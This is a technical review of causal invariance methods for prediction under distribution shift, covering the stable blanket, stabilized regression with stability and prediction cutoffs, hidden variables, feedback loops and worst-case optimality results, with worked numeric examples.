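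A predictor can have the lowest risk in every environment even if its risk varies between environments. Kühne and colleagues also simulated a nonlinear version of the five-feature system, in which X3 reveals more about Y at some values of Y than at others. The parent-based predictor's true risk was 0.16 under every intervention, but the stable blanket's true risk rose when the opponent moved Y to values where X3 was less informative. This effect accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase in the blanket's error as the bound on the interventions went from 0.25 to 1, and errors in the fitted regression accounted for the rest. The blanket's error still remained lower than the parent-based predictor's throughout.

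Interventions can also change which variables affect each other, and the analyst may know only the graph that held during training. Kühne and colleagues show (Lemma 4) that the stable blanket stays the same if the new mechanisms use only permitted features as additional inputs and create no loops. In the five-feature system, for example, X4 can start to depend on X1 and X3 without changing the blanket.

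The condition can fail when people react to a forbidden feature. Suppose a fan cools the thermometer X3 but not the room, and the analyst uses X1, X3 and the fan speed. In training, the fan speed does not depend on the thermometers. Later, someone starts to set the fan speed by the faulty thermometer X2. The fan speed and X3 are now descendants of X2, so both become forbidden and the stable blanket shrinks to {X1}. An analyst who still relies on the old graph would use a set that is no longer invariant.

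### What pooled regression achieves by itself

Pooled regression also drops the unstable features, but only in the limit of ever stronger training interventions, where its weights on features outside the stable blanket go to zero. Pfister and colleagues show this in Corollary 3.7 for linear systems without loops and two training environments, whose shifts are random with mean zero. The corollary also requires that each intervention variable act on exactly one variable and that effects along different routes not cancel.

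Collecting more observations from the same two buildings does not help, because the corollary is about the weights that least squares would find with unlimited data.

Pfister and colleagues illustrate the point with a version of the example in which the analyst observes only X1 and X2. The stable blanket is then {X1}, with a weight of 1 and a risk of 1. If Var(I) is the variance of the shift over the training environments, the pooled regression has these weights:

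- on X1: (1 + Var(I)) / (2 + Var(I))
- on X2: 1 / (2 + Var(I))

For any finite Var(I), the weight w on X2 is positive, and the weight on X1 is 1 − w, which is below X1's true effect of 1. The risk at shift I is (1 − w)² + w²·(1 + I²), which is less than 1 when I² is less than 2 + 2·Var(I).

| Var(I) in training | Weight on X2 | Risk at I = 10 | Largest shift at which pooling beats X1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
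| 0 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 11.67 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 1.54 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.99 | 14.2 |

In the last row, the pooled regression predicts slightly better than the stable blanket even at I = 10, because the training environments already contain shifts of that size. Removing X2 by hand improves prediction once the test shift is more than about 1.4 times the typical training shift if the training shifts are large, or more than twice the typical training shift if they are +1 and −1.

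### Hidden variables

The results so far assume that the analyst observes every relevant variable and that the causal graph has no cycles. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) drops both assumptions.

Xiang removes the hidden variables from the graph and draws a double-headed arrow between any two observed variables that share a hidden cause. Variables connected by a chain of double-headed arrows form a district. The Markov blanket grows to include the rest of Y's district, the districts of Y's children, and the parents of all these variables. A feature several steps away from Y can belong to the blanket, because each variable along a chain of double-headed arrows is a collider, and including it in the set opens the path to the next variable.

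This complicates the removal step. In the path I → A ↔ B ← Y, an intervention acts on A, and A shares a hidden cause with B, a child of Y. Both A and B are colliders, so leaving out either one, together with its descendants, blocks the path. A feature is a candidate for removal only if it has no directed path to Y and no arrow to a neighbour on the path. Xiang's procedure removes at least one candidate from every such path and takes the Markov blanket of Y in the remaining graph. Xiang calls the result a stable frontier and proves that it is invariant.

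Different removals can lead to different frontiers. In one of Xiang's examples, with eight features, removing X2 gives the frontier {X1, X3, X4, X5, X8}, while removing X4 gives {X1, X5, X6, X7}. Xiang reserves the name "stable blanket" for cases with a single frontier. There is only one frontier if the graph has no path of this kind, or if, whenever a path has two candidates for removal, some feature that must be removed anyway is an ancestor of both.

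When there are several frontiers, the graph may not be enough to choose between them. Kühne and colleagues construct a system in which {X1} and {X2, X3} are both frontiers. The risk of {X1} is 1/(1 + a²), where a is the strength of the effect of Y on X1, and the risk of {X2, X3} is always 0.75. {X1} is therefore much better when a = 2, with a risk of 0.2, but slightly worse when a = ½, with a risk of 0.8. The graph is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to compare the frontiers on data. The two sets can't be merged, because all three features together are not invariant. Xiang suggests removing the candidates farthest from Y, since this may leave more features to predict with, but in this system that rule always leads to {X1}, which is the wrong choice when a = ½.

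A weaker form of Lemma 2 still holds. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for any given removal, the frontier has the lowest risk in every environment among all predictors that use only the remaining features. The parents of Y are always among these features, but they no longer have a special status because they need not be invariant when there are hidden variables.

Sometimes no subset works. Suppose the number of people in a room affects both the heater setting and the temperature, nobody records it, and interventions change how people set the heater. Leaving out the heater setting fails because changes to the heater change the temperature. Including it also fails, because the setting indicates how many people are in the room, and interventions change that relationship. Xiang avoids such cases in the main results by assuming that no intervention acts on Y's district. Xiang later replaces this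 with the weaker assumption that every problematic path contains at least one candidate for removal.

### Feedback loops

Loops need a different change. A thermostat, for example, sets the heater according to the temperature, and the heater affects the temperature. Xiang groups all variables that affect each other into one component and applies the original recipe to components instead of single variables. If an intervention acts on any member of a child's component, Xiang removes the whole component and everything downstream of it. The stable blanket then consists of the other members of Y's component, that component's parents, the remaining child components and their parents.

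When there are loops but no hidden variables, the stable blanket is again unique and invariant if the equations within each component have a single solution. It can be much smaller than the Markov blanket. In an example with ten features, the Markov blanket has eight members and the stable blanket has three, because one intervention on a loop downstream of Y excludes the entire loop from the stable blanket.

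Xiang also has to make the restrictive assumption that no intervention acts on Y's own component. In the three-feature system, interventions on the heater are harmless because the heater is only a cause of the temperature. With a thermostat, the heater setting also depends on the temperature, so changing the thermostat's rule changes what a given setting implies about the room's temperature.

If a system has both loops and hidden variables, Xiang combines the two constructions by linking components through double-headed arrows. As with hidden variables alone, there may be more than one frontier, but all of them are invariant as long as no intervention acts on any component linked to Y through these arrows.

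## Why average over many subsets instead of choosing one?

An analyst who knows the causal graph can use the stable blanket directly. Without the graph, the analyst depends on an invariance test. If the test wrongly accepts an unstable subset, choosing by validation error tends to pick that subset.

Stabilized regression averages the predictions of all subsets that look both stable and predictive. Pfister and colleagues, who proposed the method, argue that any decision about invariance is uncertain and that averaging over many subsets reduces this uncertainty. Averaging also avoids an arbitrary choice when several invariant subsets predict equally well, such as the stable blanket with and without an irrelevant feature.

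### The algorithm

The method goes through the subsets of the features as follows:

1. For each subset S, regress Y on the features in S, using the pooled training data.
2. Compute a stability score for S. This is the p-value of a test of whether the expected value of Y given S is the same in every training environment.
3. Compute a prediction score for S, usually the mean squared error with a minus sign, so that higher is better.
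4. Drop every subset whose stability score is below a cutoff.
5. Drop every remaining subset whose prediction score is below a second cutoff.
6. Average the predictions of the K subsets that are left, giving each a weight of 1/K.

The weights are therefore all-or-nothing. With a stability cutoff of 0.05, subsets with p-values of 0.06 and 0.9 count equally, and a subset with a p-value of 0.04 doesn't count at all. "Stability-weighted averaging" here means filtering by stability and then taking a plain average. Equal weights make sense because a p-value does not measure how invariant a subset is. If a subset is truly invariant, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a high value is due to chance.

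Testing every subset is infeasible with more than about 15 features, so in larger problems Pfister and colleagues first screen the features and then sample subsets at random.

### The stability score

Pfister and colleagues suggest two tests for linear models with Gaussian noise. The Chow test compares one regression fitted to two environments together with two regressions fitted separately. Let RSS be the residual sum of squares, k the number of coefficients including the intercept, and N the total number of observations. The test statistic is

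F = [(RSS_together − RSS_separate) / k] / [RSS_separate / (N − 2k)].

A large F means that the separate regressions fit much better, which is evidence that the relation differs between the environments.

In the three-feature system, a separate regression on all three features gives each a weight of ⅓, and its intercept cancels the offset of X2. Its error variance is ⅓, compared with 0.4 for the pooled regression. With 100 observations from each environment, F averages about 11, far above the 5 per cent threshold of 2.4, so the test almost always rejects the full set. With 10 observations from each, F averages about 2.4 and the threshold is 3.3, so the test usually accepts it.

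The Chow test handles only two environments at a time. With more environments, the analyst has to run it on several pairs and correct for the number of tests. Pfister and colleagues recommend it for up to three environments and otherwise suggest a test based on scaled residuals, which are the residuals divided by their overall length. If one linear model holds everywhere, the distribution of the scaled residuals depends only on the feature values, and not on the unknown coefficients or noise level. The analyst can therefore simulate it exactly:

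1. Draw artificial Gaussian noise.
2. Regress the noise on the same features and scale the residuals.
3. Compute a statistic, such as the sum of the differences between the environments' mean residuals.
4. Repeat many times, and take as the p-value the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one.

This version detects the offset of X2, but a change that leaves the means alone would need a different statistic.

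### The prediction cutoff

A fixed cutoff for the prediction score would be hard to choose, since a mean squared error that is good in one dataset can be bad in another. Pfister and colleagues instead set the cutoff with a bootstrap, which imitates fresh samples by drawing observations from the data with replacement. Let Q be the subset with the best prediction score among those that passed the stability test. The analyst computes the score of Q on many bootstrap samples and sets the cutoff at a low quantile of these scores, such as 1 per cent. A subset survives if its error is no higher than Q might have shown in an unlucky sample.

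Suppose the stability test has correctly rejected every subset that contains X2. Then Q is {X1, X3}, with an error of 0.5. With 20 observations in all, the 1 per cent quantile sets the error limit at about 0.87, so {X3}, with an error of 0.667, also survives, but {X1} and the empty set do not. With 200 observations, the limit falls to about 0.62 and only {X1, X3} survives. The average therefore narrows to the best subset as the data grow.

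The cutoff is lenient. All the subsets are scored on the same observations, so an unlucky sample tends to raise all their errors together. The data therefore often determine the difference between two subsets' errors more precisely than either error. Bootstrapping Q alone does not account for this, so the cutoff admits some subsets that a direct comparison would exclude.

Raising either cutoff parameter removes subsets. Pfister and colleagues report that a stability parameter between 0.01 and 0.1 and a prediction parameter of 0.01 worked well. In Pfister's R package, the function that learns a network of variables sets both to 0.05 by default.

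### What averaging does in the three-feature system

Suppose the test wrongly accepts the full set, and that the full set and {X1, X3} are the only two survivors. The average of their regressions is

½·(0.4·X1 + 0.2·X2 + 0.4·X3) + ½·(0.5·X1 + 0.5·X3) = 0.45·X1 + 0.1·X2 + 0.45·X3.

Its risk at shift I is 0.415 + 0.01·I².

| Predictor | Risk at shift I | Training, I = ±1 | I = 2 | Test, I = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
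| Full set, chosen by validation error | 0.36 + 0.04·I² | 0.4 | 0.52 | 4.36 |
| Average of the full set and {X1, X3} | 0.415 + 0.01·I² | 0.425 | 0.455 | 1.415 |
| {X1, X3} alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging halves the weight on X2, and because the error is squared, this cuts the damage from the shift to a quarter. At I = 10, the average has a risk of 1.415, about a third of the chosen subset's risk but almost three times the right subset's. For shifts between about 1.35 and 2.9, the average does better than either subset alone.

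Part of this benefit is guaranteed under squared error, because the risk of an average equals the mean risk of its members minus a term for how much their predictions disagree. Here the members have risks of 4.36 and 0.5, so their mean risk is 2.43. Subtracting the disagreement term of 1.015 gives the average a risk of 1.415. The average can never do worse than the mean of its members in any environment, but it can do worse than the best member, as it does here.

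Averaging slightly increases the risk when the test makes no mistake. With 20 observations, the surviving subsets were {X1, X3} and {X3}, and the average of their regressions has a risk of 0.542 instead of 0.5. When the test wrongly accepts the full set and I = 10, averaging reduces the risk by about 2.9. On these figures, averaging lowers the expected risk if the test makes that mistake more than about once in 70 times.

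The two-subset case is favourable, though, because test errors tend to occur together. All the tests use the same data, so when the test of one subset misses the instability of X2, the tests of other subsets often miss it too. With 20 observations and the full set as Q, the prediction cutoff corresponds to an error of about 0.7. If {X1, X2} and {X2, X3} also pass the stability test, the average covers five subsets: these two, the full set, {X1, X3} and {X3}. Three of the five contain X2, and the risk at I = 10 is 2.85. This is still well below 4.36, but the improvement is much smaller than in the two-subset case.

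Averaging also can't compensate for a test that can't detect the kind of change in the data. Levene's test accepts all eight subsets in this system, so the full set becomes Q. With 1,000 observations per environment, the prediction cutoff corresponds to an error of about 0.43, which excludes {X1, X3}. Only the full set passes, so the average includes just that set and has a risk of 4.36.

### Other ways to weight the subsets

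Statisticians have long averaged over subsets, but they have usually weighted them by fit alone. Bayesian model averaging, for example, can weight each subset by its likelihood on the pooled data, with a penalty for the number of coefficients. With 100 observations from each of the two training environments, a common version (the Bayesian information criterion) gives the full set over 300 million times the weight of {X1, X3}. More data make the imbalance worse, because the full set really does fit the training data better.

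Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, instead derive weights that reward only stability. For each observation, they divide the probability density of Y under a model fitted to all environments by its density under a model fitted to that observation's own environment. They then multiply the subset's prior weight by the ratios for all observations. The ratios are 1 if the subset is invariant, because the two models agree, but otherwise the product shrinks as data accumulate. Leaving aside estimation error, the full set in the three-feature system typically gets about a sixth of an invariant subset's weight after 20 observations and about a hundred-millionth after 200.

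These weights fall gradually as evidence against a subset builds up, instead of dropping to zero at a cutoff. But Wu and colleagues designed them to identify the invariant features, not to average predictions, and their guarantee that the weights concentrate on the right subset assumes that only one subset is invariant. The three-feature system has four invariant subsets, which would get equal weight with equal priors and no estimation error. An average over all four has a risk of 0.70 at every shift, because a quarter of the weight goes to the empty set, which predicts 0 for every room. Stabilized regression avoids this with its prediction cutoff.

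### Simulations

Pfister and colleagues tested their method on random linear systems in two simulations, each with 1,000 repetitions. The simulations used five training environments and ten test environments, which differed in the means of certain features. The shifts in these means were random, between −1 and 1 in training and between −10 and 10 in testing.

| | Small systems | Large systems |
|---|---|---|
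| Variables, including Y | 11 | 1,001 |
| Features that shift | 4, chosen at random | each child of Y, with probability 0.9 |
| Observations per environment | 250 | 100 |
| Repetitions where the Markov and stable blankets coincide | 542 | 643 |
| Repetitions where they differ | 458 | 357 |

Pfister and colleagues ran stabilized regression with the scaled-residual test on differences in means and set both cutoff parameters to 0.01. In the small systems, they compared it with least squares, the Lasso, anchor regression and instrumental variables. The Lasso is a version of least squares that penalises the total size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Anchor regression adds a penalty of strength γ on the part of the residuals that the environment labels explain. Pfister and colleagues implemented instrumental variables as anchor regression with γ set to 1,000.

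In the three-feature system, only the mean of X2 differs between environments, so the penalty acts only on the weight of X2. The effect is the same as multiplying the variance of the shifts by γ, and the weight on X2 in the regression on all three features becomes 1/(3 + 2γ). This weight is 0.2 when γ = 1, as in ordinary least squares, and about 0.0005 when γ = 1,000. A moderate γ therefore protects against moderately larger shifts, and a very large γ protects against almost any shift.

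When the two blankets coincided, no feature in the Markov blanket was unstable, and all the methods predicted about equally well in the small systems. Instrumental variables did slightly worse, which Pfister and colleagues attribute to its higher variance. When the blankets differed, stabilized regression had the lowest errors in the test environments. Least squares and the Lasso still used unstable features. So did anchor regression, because cross-validation on the training environments had chosen a γ suited to the mild shifts there. Instrumental variables was the only other method expected to handle the larger shifts, but it still did worse than stabilized regression.

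The large systems had 1,000 features and only 500 training observations, so ordinary least squares was not usable. Pfister and colleagues used Lasso-based versions of anchor regression and instrumental variables, and screened the features down to ten before applying stabilized regression. The pattern was the same, with an even wider gap between stabilized regression and instrumental variables.

Pfister and colleagues take this gap as evidence that averaging can outperform a direct search for the best stable predictor. With unlimited data, the two methods have the same target in these systems, so the gap must come from how they handle limited data. But besides averaging, stabilized regression also tests subsets and discards most of them, whereas instrumental variables fits one set of coefficients to all the features under a heavy penalty. Neither simulation included choosing only the most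 predictive accepted subset, which would keep the filtering but remove the averaging, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from each.

The simulations also suit the method in other ways. The relations are linear, the noise is Gaussian, no intervention changes the equation for Y, and the environments differ in their means, which the chosen test measures. The results show that stabilized regression works when its assumptions hold and the test shifts are up to ten times as large as the training shifts.

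### Sorting features into stable and unstable

An average over many subsets doesn't directly show which features matter. Pfister and colleagues propose three importance scores for this:

- The weight score of a feature is the total weight of the subsets that contain it.
- The coefficient score is the average absolute size of its coefficient. The published formula averages over all subsets without their weights, but the score could not then respond to the stability cutoff, so the weights presumably belong in it.
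- The permutation score is the relative increase in the squared error when the analyst shuffles the feature's values at random. It works with any type of regression.

The method is run twice to separate stable from unstable features. The first run is ordinary stabilized regression. The second has no stability cutoff and scores each subset by its error in the environment where it predicts best, so it picks up any feature that is useful in at least one environment. Features with a high score in the first run are candidates for the stable blanket. Features that score much higher without the cutoff than with it are candidates for the non-stable blanket, the part of the Markov blanket outside the stable blanket.

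With plenty of data, the ordinary run keeps only {X1, X3} in the three-feature system, and the run without the stability cutoff keeps only the full set. The weight scores are then:

| Feature | With stability cutoff | Without stability cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference correctly singles out X2. It doesn't separate causes from effects, since X1 and X3 get identical scores.

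Pfister and colleagues used coefficient scores to test how well each method sorted features into the stable and non-stable blankets. They included only repetitions where both blankets contained at least one feature, which left 386 for the small systems and 248 for the large ones. The ordinary run recovered the stable blanket best, and the difference between the runs was best for the non-stable blanket. Least squares and anchor regression recovered the Markov blanket well but could not split it into its stable and unstable parts. Instrumental variables also ranked unstable features lower, though less reliably than stabilized regression.

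Pfister and colleagues developed this sorting for a study of mouse proteins, where a biologist may want to know which genes relate to a target in the same way under different diets. An unstable feature is then a finding in itself, not just something to remove.

### Stabilized classification

Kühne and colleagues extend the method to yes-or-no targets, such as whether a driver will make a claim. They call this stabilized classification and believe they are the first to make this extension. It keeps the equal weights, the bootstrap and both filters, but replaces the regressions with classifiers that output a probability. The prediction score is based on cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier heavily for giving a low probability to the actual outcome. The final prediction averages the surviving classifiers' probabilities. As with squared error, the cross-entropy of this average is never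 higher than the mean cross-entropy of the individual classifiers.

The invariance test needs more care with a yes-or-no target, because the variance of the residuals depends on the predicted probability. It is 0.25 for a driver with a 50 per cent chance of a claim, but only 0.09 for one with a 10 per cent chance. An environment with more low-risk drivers therefore has a lower residual variance, even if the relation between the features and claims is the same as in other environments. A test that compares variances, such as Levene's, would then wrongly reject an invariant subset.

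Kühne and colleagues list four tests that avoid this problem:

- One fits a single classifier to all environments and checks whether its mean residual differs between them.
- Another predicts both the target and the environment from the features in S, and checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. If S is invariant, they should not be.
- A third checks whether the environment label helps predict the target once the features in S are known, by comparing a classifier that has the true labels with one that has shuffled labels.
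- The last does the same in the other direction, and checks whether the target helps predict the environment.

All four tests work with flexible classifiers such as random forests, so the analyst does not have to assume a linear relation. In their light-tunnel experiment, Kühne and colleagues used the second test and set both cutoff parameters to 0.05 without tuning. Only one of the 128 subsets passed both filters, so the ensemble contained a single classifier.

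## Is the most predictive invariant subset also the safest in the worst case?

By Lemma 2, the stable blanket has the lowest risk in every environment among predictors that leave out the forbidden descendants. A predictor that uses those descendants could still have a lower worst-case risk. The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compares a regression on an invariant subset with all other predictors, but the theorem's set of test distributions depends on the subset.

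### A different worst case for each subset

For a subset S*, the theorem covers all distributions in which Y given S* behaves as it did in training, so the family of distributions depends on the subset. In the three-feature system, the family for {X1} includes environments in which the thermometer X3 is broken. The regression on {X1} has a risk of 1 in all these environments, while the risk of the regression on {X1, X3} can be arbitrarily high.

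The order reverses in the family for {X1, X3}. This family fixes how Y depends on X1 and X3 but lets them have any distribution, including one in which X3 is always about 20 above X1. Y then lies about halfway between them, 10 above X1. The regression on {X1} has a risk of about 100 there, while the regression on {X1, X3} still has a risk of 0.5. Each subset is therefore optimal in its own family, but its risk can be arbitrarily large in the other's.

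The second family also contains distributions that can't occur, such as one in which Y is on average 10 above X1. No intervention on the features can produce this as long as Y := X1 + noise.

Kühne and colleagues extend the theorem to yes-or-no targets and other losses but note that the same problem remains. To compare subsets, they fix one set of environments, 𝓔, in advance. The analyst states which features' equations can change, and 𝓔 contains the environments that can result. The worst-case risk of every predictor f is then its highest risk R_e(f) over all e in this same 𝓔. For example, if only the equation of X2 can change, the worst-case risk is 2 for the empty set, 1 for {X1} and 0.5 for {X1, X3}.

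### When no predictor beats the stable blanket

Kühne and colleagues give two assumptions, A1 and A2, under which the stable blanket is worst-case optimal. These are unrelated to the A1 and A2 of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. Let SB be the stable blanket, F the forbidden descendants and N all the other features. Let CH(Y) be the children of Y, CH_int(Y) its intervened children, and DE(·) descendants.

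- **A1.** For every environment e in 𝓔 there is an environment e′ in 𝓔 with two properties. The features in SB have the same distribution in e and e′, and in e′ the forbidden descendants add no information about Y once the other features are known: Y ⊥ X_F | X_N.
- **A2.** Any child of Y that descends from an intervened child is itself an intervened child: CH(Y) ∩ DE(CH_int(Y)) ⊆ CH_int(Y). Also, for every e in 𝓔 there is an e′ in 𝓔 in which independent noise replaces the equation of every intervened child, and all other equations stay as they are in e.

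A2 implies A1 and is easier to check, because its first part concerns only the graph. Theorem 5 states that under either assumption, every predictor f satisfies

max over e of R_e(f) ≥ max over e of R_e(f_SB),

where f_SB is the stable-blanket predictor. (If there is no maximum, the least upper bound takes its place.) The theorem allows f to be any function of any features, including the forbidden ones.

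The proof compares f with the stable blanket in the environments that A1 provides:

1. Take any environment e and the matching e′.
2. In e′, the forbidden descendants add nothing to the other features. The best predictor from all features is therefore the best one from N, which is f_SB. So R_e′(f) ≥ R_e′(f_SB).
3. The features in SB have the same distribution in e and e′, and so does Y given these features. So R_e′(f_SB) = R_e(f_SB).
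4. For every e, there is thus an environment in which f has at least as high a risk as f_SB has in e.

The theorem here needs A1 because the bad environment must already be in 𝓔, whereas in Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' proof the adversary can construct it freely.

The three-feature system satisfies A2 if the thermometer X2 can fail completely and show random numbers. The graph condition holds because X2 has no descendants. If the noise is Gaussian and the thermometer is broken, no predictor has a risk below 0.5. The regression on {X1, X3} has a risk of exactly 0.5 in every environment, so it is worst-case optimal.

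Kühne and colleagues also give a medical example where Y is a health outcome and its children are sensor readings or patients' answers to questionnaires. A2 is plausible in this example if manipulating one reading or answer does not affect the others, and if 𝓔 includes environments in which all those that can be manipulated are pure noise.

With hidden variables, the theorem also applies to any stable frontier that Xiang defines, provided a matching version of A1 holds. Kühne and colleagues leave the extension of A2 open.

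### Why the interventions must be strong

A1 fails if interventions can only shift X2 by a limited amount. The shifted thermometer still rises one for one with the temperature, so it stays informative in every environment. A predictor can use this information by giving X2 a small weight.

Suppose the shift I takes any value between −b and b. The linear predictor with the lowest worst-case risk gives X2 a weight of 1/(3 + 2b²) and splits the remaining weight equally between X1 and X3. Its worst-case risk is (1 + b²)/(3 + 2b²).

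| Largest shift b | Weight on X2 | Worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of {X1, X3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.498 | 0.5 |

The stable blanket is never optimal here, but the difference is small unless the bound b is tight, and the better predictor requires the analyst to know b. The predictor in the first row is the pooled regression on all three features, and its risk is 4.36 if the shift is 10.

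In Proposition 6, Kühne and colleagues relax A1 so that X2 need not be completely uninformative in any environment. They require only a sequence of environments in which the stable blanket gets ever closer to the best predictor for each environment. For example, suppose the offset varies randomly within a building, with variance v. With Gaussian noise, the best predictor for that building has risk (1 + v)/(3 + 2v), which approaches 0.5 as v grows.

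A constant offset of any size fails this condition, because the best predictor for that building subtracts the offset and has a risk of ⅓. But if constant offsets can be arbitrarily large, the stable blanket is still the best linear predictor in the worst case, because any nonzero weight on X2 makes the worst-case risk infinite.

### One strong intervention or many

The condition that inspired A1 comes from *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020). They study models of the form Y := f(X) + noise, where f is called the causal function and hidden variables can affect both the features X and the noise. The features can also include effects of Y, such as X2 in the three-feature system. Because X2 depends on Y, it contains the noise in Y, so this noise can play the role of the hidden variable.

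An intervention is "confounding-removing" if it makes all the features independent of the hidden variables. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the causal function has the lowest worst-case risk if the set of possible interventions includes at least one confounding-removing intervention. One is enough because the causal function's risk equals the noise variance in every environment. The stable blanket's risk can differ between environments, so A1 requires a matching strong intervention for each environment.

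In another respect A1 is less demanding, because it requires only that the forbidden descendants lose their information about Y, whereas a confounding-removing intervention must disconnect every feature from the noise in Y. If interventions in the three-feature system can reach only X2, the working thermometer X3 still contains that noise, so none of these interventions is confounding-removing. The causal function, X1, then has a risk of 1, twice that of the stable blanket.

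Shifts preserve the link with the hidden variables, and under bounded shifts the causal function is generally not optimal. Christiansen and colleagues show that the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over the assumed set of interventions does at least as well in the worst case as the causal function if the real interventions all belong to that set, but can do worse if some fall outside it. Suppose the analyst observes only X1 and X2 and assumes shifts of at most 1. The best linear predictor is then ⅔·X1 + ⅓·X2, with a worst-case risk of 0.667, compared with 1 for X1 alone. If the shift is actually 10, the risk of this predictor rises to 11.67, while the risk of X1 alone remains 1.

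They also show that a worst-case optimal predictor may exist but be impossible to identify from the training data, for example when interventions move the features outside their training range. Kühne and colleagues set this problem aside and prove their results for the true conditional means.

### A forbidden feature that stays informative

Even very strong interventions on the intervened children may not be enough if A2's graph condition fails. Kühne and colleagues show this in their Example 7, which has a yes-or-no target and two features:

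- Y is 0 or 1, each with probability ½.
- X2 is 0 or 1 and can depend on Y in any way. Interventions can change this dependence.
- X1 := Y if X2 = 0. If X2 = 1, X1 equals Y with probability 1 − p and is wrong with probability p, where p is below ½.

For example, Y could be whether a machine part is faulty, X1 the result of a test, and X2 the test mode, with 0 for careful and 1 for quick. The careful test is always right, and the quick test is wrong in a fraction p of cases. Staff can choose the mode however they like, even based on what they know about the part.

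X2 is an intervened child of Y, and X1 is a descendant of X2. Both are forbidden, so the stable blanket is empty. Its predictor gives every part a 0.5 probability of being faulty. The Brier risk, which is the expected squared difference between the outcome and the predicted probability, is therefore 0.25 in every environment.

Now consider a predictor that uses both features:

| Mode X2 | Result X1 | Predicted probability that Y = 1 |
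|---|---|---|
| 0 (careful) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (careful) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (quick) | 0 | p |
| 1 (quick) | 1 | 1 − p |

In careful mode it makes no error. In quick mode the result is right with probability 1 − p, which gives a squared error of p², and wrong with probability p, which gives (1 − p)². The expected loss in quick mode is

(1 − p)·p² + p·(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

The overall risk is the probability of quick mode times p(1 − p), so it is at most p(1 − p) in every environment. With p = 0.1, this bound is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the stable blanket.

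This works although {X1, X2} is not an invariant subset. If staff use quick mode for all parts, a positive quick test means a 90 per cent chance of a fault, but if they use it only for parts they know to be sound, a positive quick test is always a false alarm. The predictor still gives 0.9 in the second case, but false alarms are rare, and its overall risk is only 0.045. {X1} and {X2} are not invariant either, so with enough different training environments, a search over invariant subsets would find only the empty set, and averaging over the accepted subsets would not help.

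The test's accuracy in each mode stays the same when interventions change the mode, so whatever staff do, the result is right at least 90 per cent of the time when p = 0.1. A1 requires an environment in which the two features together carry no information about Y, and no such environment exists here. The predictor in the table uses this fixed accuracy, because it treats the mode as if someone had set it without regard to the part. Its advantage shrinks as the quick test gets worse. Its worst-case risk is 0.24 at p = 0.4, and the advantage disappears at p = ½, where the quick test is no better than a coin toss.

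### How general the failure is

Proposition 14 of Kühne and colleagues generalizes Example 7. For every graph that violates A2's graph condition, there is a system with that graph, and a set of environments, in which some predictor has a lower squared-error risk than the stable blanket in every environment. The set of environments still satisfies the second part of A2, with independent noise replacing the equations of the intervened children.

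The proof uses a child of Y that descends from an intervened child but is not itself intervened on. In a linear system, the analyst can subtract the effects of this feature's other parents. The remainder is a noisy measurement of Y that no intervention can disturb, and adding it to the stable blanket lowers the risk.

Suppose the three-feature system also includes a measuring instrument X4 := Y + X2 + noise, again with noise of variance 1. The stable blanket excludes X4 because it descends from X2, so the blanket is still {X1, X3}, with a risk of 0.5. But X4 − X2 equals Y plus noise, even if the values of X2 are random. Averaging X1, X3 and X4 − X2 therefore gives a predictor with a risk of ⅓ in every environment. This predictor is safe only as long as the equation for X4 stays the same.

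The proposition is consistent with the stable blanket being optimal in some systems with such a graph. If the parents determine Y exactly, for example, the stable blanket predicts Y perfectly. The graph condition guarantees optimality under strong interventions, but when the condition fails, whether the stable blanket is optimal depends on the equations.

### When people react to the predictor

Environments can also change because of the predictor itself, as when an insurer's customers choose another car colour to get a lower premium. Kühne and colleagues model this as a prediction-intervention game. It is a type of Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds:

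1. The leader (the insurer) chooses a predictor f.
2. The follower (the policyholders) sees f and picks the environment in 𝓔 that best serves its own objective.
3. The leader incurs the risk of f in that environment.

Treating the policyholders as a single follower is a simplification, but many people who each adjust their own features have the same effect on the leader as a single follower would, under some conditions on what each person can observe.

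Kühne and colleagues give US credit scoring as a real example. Some companies charge a fee to add a loan applicant, in name only, as an authorised user of a stranger's well-managed credit card account. The account's history improves the applicant's credit record without changing how they repay. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28 per cent of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category. FICO, which develops credit scores, announced in 2007 that it would exclude authorised-user accounts, but reduced their weight instead after warnings that exclusion might break lending rules. Excluding them leaves overall accuracy statistically unchanged but makes the score less accurate for people with few accounts of their own.

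A predictor based only on the parents of Y removes the incentive for this kind of manipulation. If the insurer prices only on safety features that prevent claims, a customer can lower the premium only by reducing the actual risk. The stable blanket adds effects of Y that the follower can't manipulate, and Theorem 3 shows that it leaves the leader at least as well off as the parents for two types of follower:

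- an adversary, who wants to make the leader's risk as high as possible
- a follower whose utility is the expected value of α + β·f(X) − c_e(X), where α and β are constants and c_e(X) is a cost that does not depend on f.

The second type includes policyholders who want a low predicted risk but have to pay for changes to their car. The proof uses the fact that, in each environment, the average prediction from any invariant subset equals the average of Y. Switching from the parents to the stable blanket therefore doesn't change what the follower gains from each environment or which environment it picks. By Lemma 2, the stable blanket's risk in that environment is no higher than the parents' risk.

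For other objectives, the parents can do better than the stable blanket. In Kühne and colleagues' Example 9, the follower sets X1 to 0 or 1 and wants to minimize the average squared prediction. The probability that Y = 1 is ½ if X1 = 0 and ⅓ if X1 = 1, and a second feature is X2 := X1·Y. The only parent is X1, and the stable blanket is {X1, X2}.

| Predictor | Average squared prediction, X1 = 0 | Average squared prediction, X1 = 1 | Follower's choice | Leader's Brier risk |
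|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 0.25 | 0.111 | X1 = 1 | 0.222 |
| Stable blanket | 0.25 | 0.333 | X1 = 0 | 0.25 |

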